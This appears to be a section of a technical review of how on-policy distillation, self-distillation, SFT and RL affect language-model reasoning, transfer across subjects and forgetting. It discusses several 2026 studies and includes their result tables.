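Whether on-policy distillation improves performance in subjects outside the training domain seems to depend on how closely the teacher and student are related. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, call a teacher and student same-origin if both descend from the same base model. In such pairs, the teacher is usually the student after further RL. Their students were DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models, which other developers had already trained further.

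Students of a same-origin teacher approached its score on LiveCodeBench whether they had trained on mathematics or programming prompts. Training on programming or science prompts also improved their mathematics. With a cross-origin teacher, mathematics prompts helped programming much less than programming prompts did. A stronger 14B cross-origin teacher produced a worse 7B student than a same-origin teacher did.

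The content of the problems mattered surprisingly little. Li, Kong and colleagues built one set of 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts and another that it had failed in all four. An ordinary trace-distillation pipeline would have discarded the second set, but students trained on either set reached nearly the same accuracy.

A likely reason is that a same-origin teacher differs from the student only by some extra training, and the effects of that training appear in text on any subject. A student that learns to match the teacher on algebra then also moves towards it on programming. Li, Kong and colleagues found some support for this by comparing the 16 tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability at each position. The overlap grew during training with same-origin teachers, but stayed flat or shrank with cross-origin ones. But the cross-origin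 teachers in their main comparisons were also larger than the students, so size may explain part of the difference.

Students also copy their teachers' weaknesses in the same way. The teacher JustRL-1.5B was good at mathematics but worse than the student at science. Training with it lowered the student's GPQA score below its starting point, even when the training prompts were about science. This complicates a common industry practice in which several specialist teachers each score the prompts in their own field. In one of Li, Kong and colleagues' experiments, giving more prompts to the mathematics teacher lowered the student's mathematics scores. The science teacher shared the student's origin and happened to be very good at mathematics, so the student had been learning mathematics from it.

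Same-origin distillation is a more limited remedy than these results suggest, because it depends on a model already trained by RL, as does Hou and colleagues' best SFT data. It therefore makes sense mainly for combining several specialists into one model or restoring abilities a model has lost.

### Prompts and harder problems

Deriving the teacher and student from the same model doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B by RL on mathematics and another on programming, then used each as a teacher for the original model. The table gives the student's mathematics score, in percent, after distillation on 48 prompts.

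| Teacher | Mathematics prompts | Programming prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by RL on mathematics | 46.5 | 30.9 |
| Trained by RL on programming | 24.8 | 34.1 |

Each teacher worked best with prompts from the dataset it had been trained on, even when the test was in the other subject. Li, Kong and colleagues saw no such dependence, perhaps because they used thousands of prompts instead of 48. Small sets can work well if they suit the teacher and student. With the mathematics teacher, the student reached 44.7% after 3,840 attempts at a single mathematics prompt, compared with 46.8% after 3,840 different prompts.

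Some gains outside the training subject don't depend on the teacher's skill in the subject that improves. In another of Wang, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, training on 48 programming prompts raised a student's score on the GPQA science questions from 45.5% to 61.8%. Its teacher scored only 45.3%, so the student can't have copied the extra science ability from it. The student's responses to the science questions had become longer, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the gain.

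Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained three teachers from Qwen3-8B by RL, each on a different mathematics dataset, and distilled each one back into the original Qwen3-8B. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on GSM8K and MATH-500, but on AMC 2023 and two years of AIME they scored on average 8.6 points below the original model.

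That drop is partly a result of how the researchers chose the tests. They counted a test as in-domain only if all three teachers had kept more than 97% of the original model's score. On each out-of-domain test, therefore, at least one teacher had got worse, and a student that copies such a teacher should get worse too. The teachers had lost 11.4 points on average, more than the students did.

A comparison with Qwen3-32B as the teacher mostly avoids this problem, because that model generally outscored the student. The student reached 99% of its teacher's score on the in-domain tests but still lost 3 points on the out-of-domain tests. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with prompts from OpenR1, a broader dataset, the student improved on all five tests. If the added prompts resembled competition problems, AIME was no longer out-of-domain for that student, but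 the fix still takes little effort.

Their most controlled experiment is also more encouraging than the paper's conclusion. They pretrained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, trained a teacher from it by RL on problems with 11 to 14, and distilled the teacher into a student on the same range. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, the student achieved 76% to 86% of the teacher's improvement, compared with at least 93% on the training range.

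A student distilled from one teacher for programming and another for long documents improved at both skills, but combining them was harder. On questions about long pieces of code, the student scored 44%, the same as before distillation, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried mixing in programming prompts scored by the original model, to keep the student close to it. For a student trained on GSM8K, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's 65.8%. That lead is 4 of 240 attempts, so the evidence supports a recovery to the original level but not an improvement on it. Every developer can easily add these prompts because they already have the original model.

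### Self-distillation

A developer without a separate teacher model can use the student as its own teacher by giving it extra information. In self-distillation, one copy of the model, the student, receives only the question, while another copy, the teacher, also receives a correct solution. The student writes a response and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The method requires reference solutions or correct answers that the model produced earlier.

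In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues at Microsoft Research, KAIST and Seoul National University examined how the extra information changes the reasoning. They gave DeepSeek's 7B student 100 fairly hard mathematics problems. Without help, it solved 30% of them, wrote about 13,000 tokens per response and used words such as "wait" or "perhaps" 183 times. With a full solution in the prompt, it solved 98% in about 1,900 tokens per response and used such words 9 times.

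They then trained the same model by SFT on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. The table gives scores in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Its own unaided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every response in both sets was correct, and the same model wrote them all, so neither wrong answers nor an unfamiliar author can explain the loss. A student that copies the informed responses is like the imitator in Ortega and colleagues' box example.

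Letting the student write its own text didn't solve the problem. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions lowered the same model's score by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, whereas RL raised both slightly. Keeping only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning, reduced the damage. Ortega and colleagues proposed having the expert correct the student's own attempts, but this doesn't teach the student to search, because an expert who already knows the answer has no reason to demonstrate checking or changing course.

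To test whether the missing expressions of doubt caused the decline, Kim, Luo and colleagues ran ordinary RL but penalised ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. The penalty changed both response length and expressed doubt, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. In the related study *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), four models trained on their own traces without such expressions all scored lower on AIME 2024. Three dropped by only two to four problems, while the fourth, DeepSeek's 7B student, fell from 50% to 30%.

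Self-distillation works better when the test resembles the training data. In earlier experiments, it had beaten RL in chemistry and programming while shortening the responses. According to Kim, Luo and colleagues, the chemistry set contained only six types of question, and the same 131 programming problems served for both training and testing. When they varied the number of mathematics questions, self-distillation improved performance quickly with up to 128 questions but fell behind RL at 512. On AIME and MATH-500, it hurt performance most when the training set was smallest.

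Shorter reasoning need not lower accuracy. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a self-distillation run that shortened a Qwen3.5 model's reasoning and preserved its performance. A developer who tries this should still test the model on unfamiliar problems before treating the shorter responses as an improvement.

### Forgetting under SFT and RL

Many researchers recommend RL over SFT because RL seems to damage existing abilities less. Thinking Machines Lab cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) as finding that RL causes less forgetting than training on other models' text. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data.

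A simple case shows why on-policy data could have this effect. Suppose a model can solve a problem by two methods, one it uses in 20% of its attempts and another it uses in 0.1%. During RL it will succeed with the familiar method about 200 times as often, so training mostly reinforces that one. SFT on a teacher's traces might instead train the model to use only the rare one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.2), or 1.6, if the model switches entirely to the familiar method, and log(1/0.001), or 6.9, if it switches entirely to the rare one. SFT would therefore move the model much further, although it solves the problem either way.

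The text must also stay on-policy throughout training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on its own responses, and its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch of text differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each update moves the model further from the version that wrote the data.

On-policy distillation can repair such losses. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts. The table gives scores in percent.

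| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| After SFT on documents alone | 43 | 45 |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The last model recovered nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and kept what it had learned about the documents. This is one run on one company's data, but the access requirement is easy to meet because a developer needs only a saved copy of the model from before the damage.

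RL doesn't always protect earlier abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained all three of their teachers by RL, on text the teachers generated themselves, and the teachers lost more on AMC and AIME than the students distilled from them. But in Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL on mathematics improved scores on all twelve tests. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, which could improve a lot with any reasoning training, whereas Qwen3-8B had already had a lot of that training and had more ability to lose.

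### Solutions that RL doesn't find

RL builds on a model's own successes, so it may miss solutions that a teacher's traces would supply. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an RL-trained model's lead over its base model shrinks as the number of attempts per problem grows. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

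*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tries to reconcile conflicting comparisons of RL and distillation. It reports that RL is better at improving accuracy on a single attempt, while distillation more efficiently extends what a model can solve in many attempts. The paper attributes this difference to their training objectives. SFT heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so the student spreads its probability over all of the teacher's methods. RL lets a model concentrate on whichever method works best.

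A made-up example with two problems shows how RL can score higher with one attempt per problem and distillation can score higher with many. After RL, a model solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. After distillation, it solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 5%. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the distilled model 27.5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the RL model still solves only the first, while the distilled model has a 96% chance of solving both.

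The distinction also affects which kind of distillation to use. Like RL, on-policy distillation with the score given above favours one good method over covering them all, and the student can't receive credit for a method it never tries. Thinking Machines Lab therefore uses SFT to introduce new behaviour and on-policy distillation to refine it. But in Kim, Shrestha and colleagues' earlier comparison, teacher traces widened the students' range only when the traces introduced something new.

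### RL after SFT

If SFT widens a model's range and RL makes it more reliable, a developer should get the most from using them in that order. Several groups have proposed mixing the two losses in one stage instead, and reported that this beat the simple sequence. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Limozin and colleagues, which found that bugs in the training software had produced some of those gains and that, after corrections, SFT followed by RL did best.

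Yu and colleagues' survey cites two studies in which early SFT checkpoints were better starting points for RL than later ones. Long training on one set of traces can leave a student with too few different approaches to explore during RL, so the student with the best score after SFT may not be the one that RL improves most. One proposed way to choose a checkpoint is to measure how many problems it solves when given many attempts at each, instead of its accuracy on a single attempt.

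In work on models that reason about images, SFT helped later RL mainly when the starting model was weak, and could harm it when the model was already strong. In one comparison, RL alone beat SFT followed by RL, as well as methods that alternated or merged the two.

In the Qwen3 results, adding RL after distillation raised the GPQA score by 5.7 points, but the table doesn't show which subjects the RL covered, so the gain may not come from transfer to new subjects. RL takes far more compute than SFT, but a capable base model can start with RL directly, without a teacher's traces.

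### Weaker teachers

Traces from a small, freely available model would remove most of the access problem if they taught a larger student well. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* tested this with RL-trained Qwen2.5 teachers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and students of 7 to 32 billion. The teachers generated one solution to each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, and the students were trained on these solutions with SFT.

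The paper reports that this recovered up to 94% of the improvement from RL. That figure comes from a single pair, a 1.5B teacher and a 7B student specialised in mathematics, on one mathematics test. It also depends on discarding every trace with a wrong final answer. Without that filter, the same pair recovered 58%. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Student before | All traces | Correct traces only | RL on the student |
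|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 7B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 1.5B → 7B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 1.5B → 14B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 1.5B → 32B | 59.0 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 82.2 |
| 14B → 32B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

The percentage recovered is a misleading measure, because the researchers calculate it from the teacher's score instead of the student's:

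recovered = (student after − teacher) / (student after RL − teacher)

For the 1.5B teacher with correct traces, this gives (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. For the 0.5B teacher with all of its traces, it gives 41%, even though that student's score fell by 8 points. The raw scores are better evidence, and they show that a teacher slightly worse than its student can raise the student's score by 14 to 19 points if a verifier selects the traces.

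The 14B teacher counts as weaker than the 32B student only because it is smaller. It scored 20 points higher on the test than the student did before training, so that row is an ordinary case of learning from a better teacher.

The students may have learned mainly to reason at length, which their small teachers could already do. With all traces included, a 7B student scored 71.2% after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 67.2% after learning from a 32B model without reasoning training. Even the 1.5B teacher's wrong solutions raised the student to 70.2%.

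The results are much weaker outside mathematics, where the only test was GPQA. Each student answered its 198 questions once, so a typical score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Training on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces barely changed the 14B and 32B students' scores. Training on only the correct traces raised the 14B student's score from 28.3% to 39.9%, close to the 40.4% it reached with RL, and the 32B student's from 35.9% to 38.9%, compared with 49.5% with RL. The 7B student's score more than doubled, but it started at 14.1%, well below guessing, so much of the gain probably came from giving answers in a readable form.

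This method requires questions with known answers and a small model already trained to reason. The teachers in this study came from a public collection of RL-trained models.
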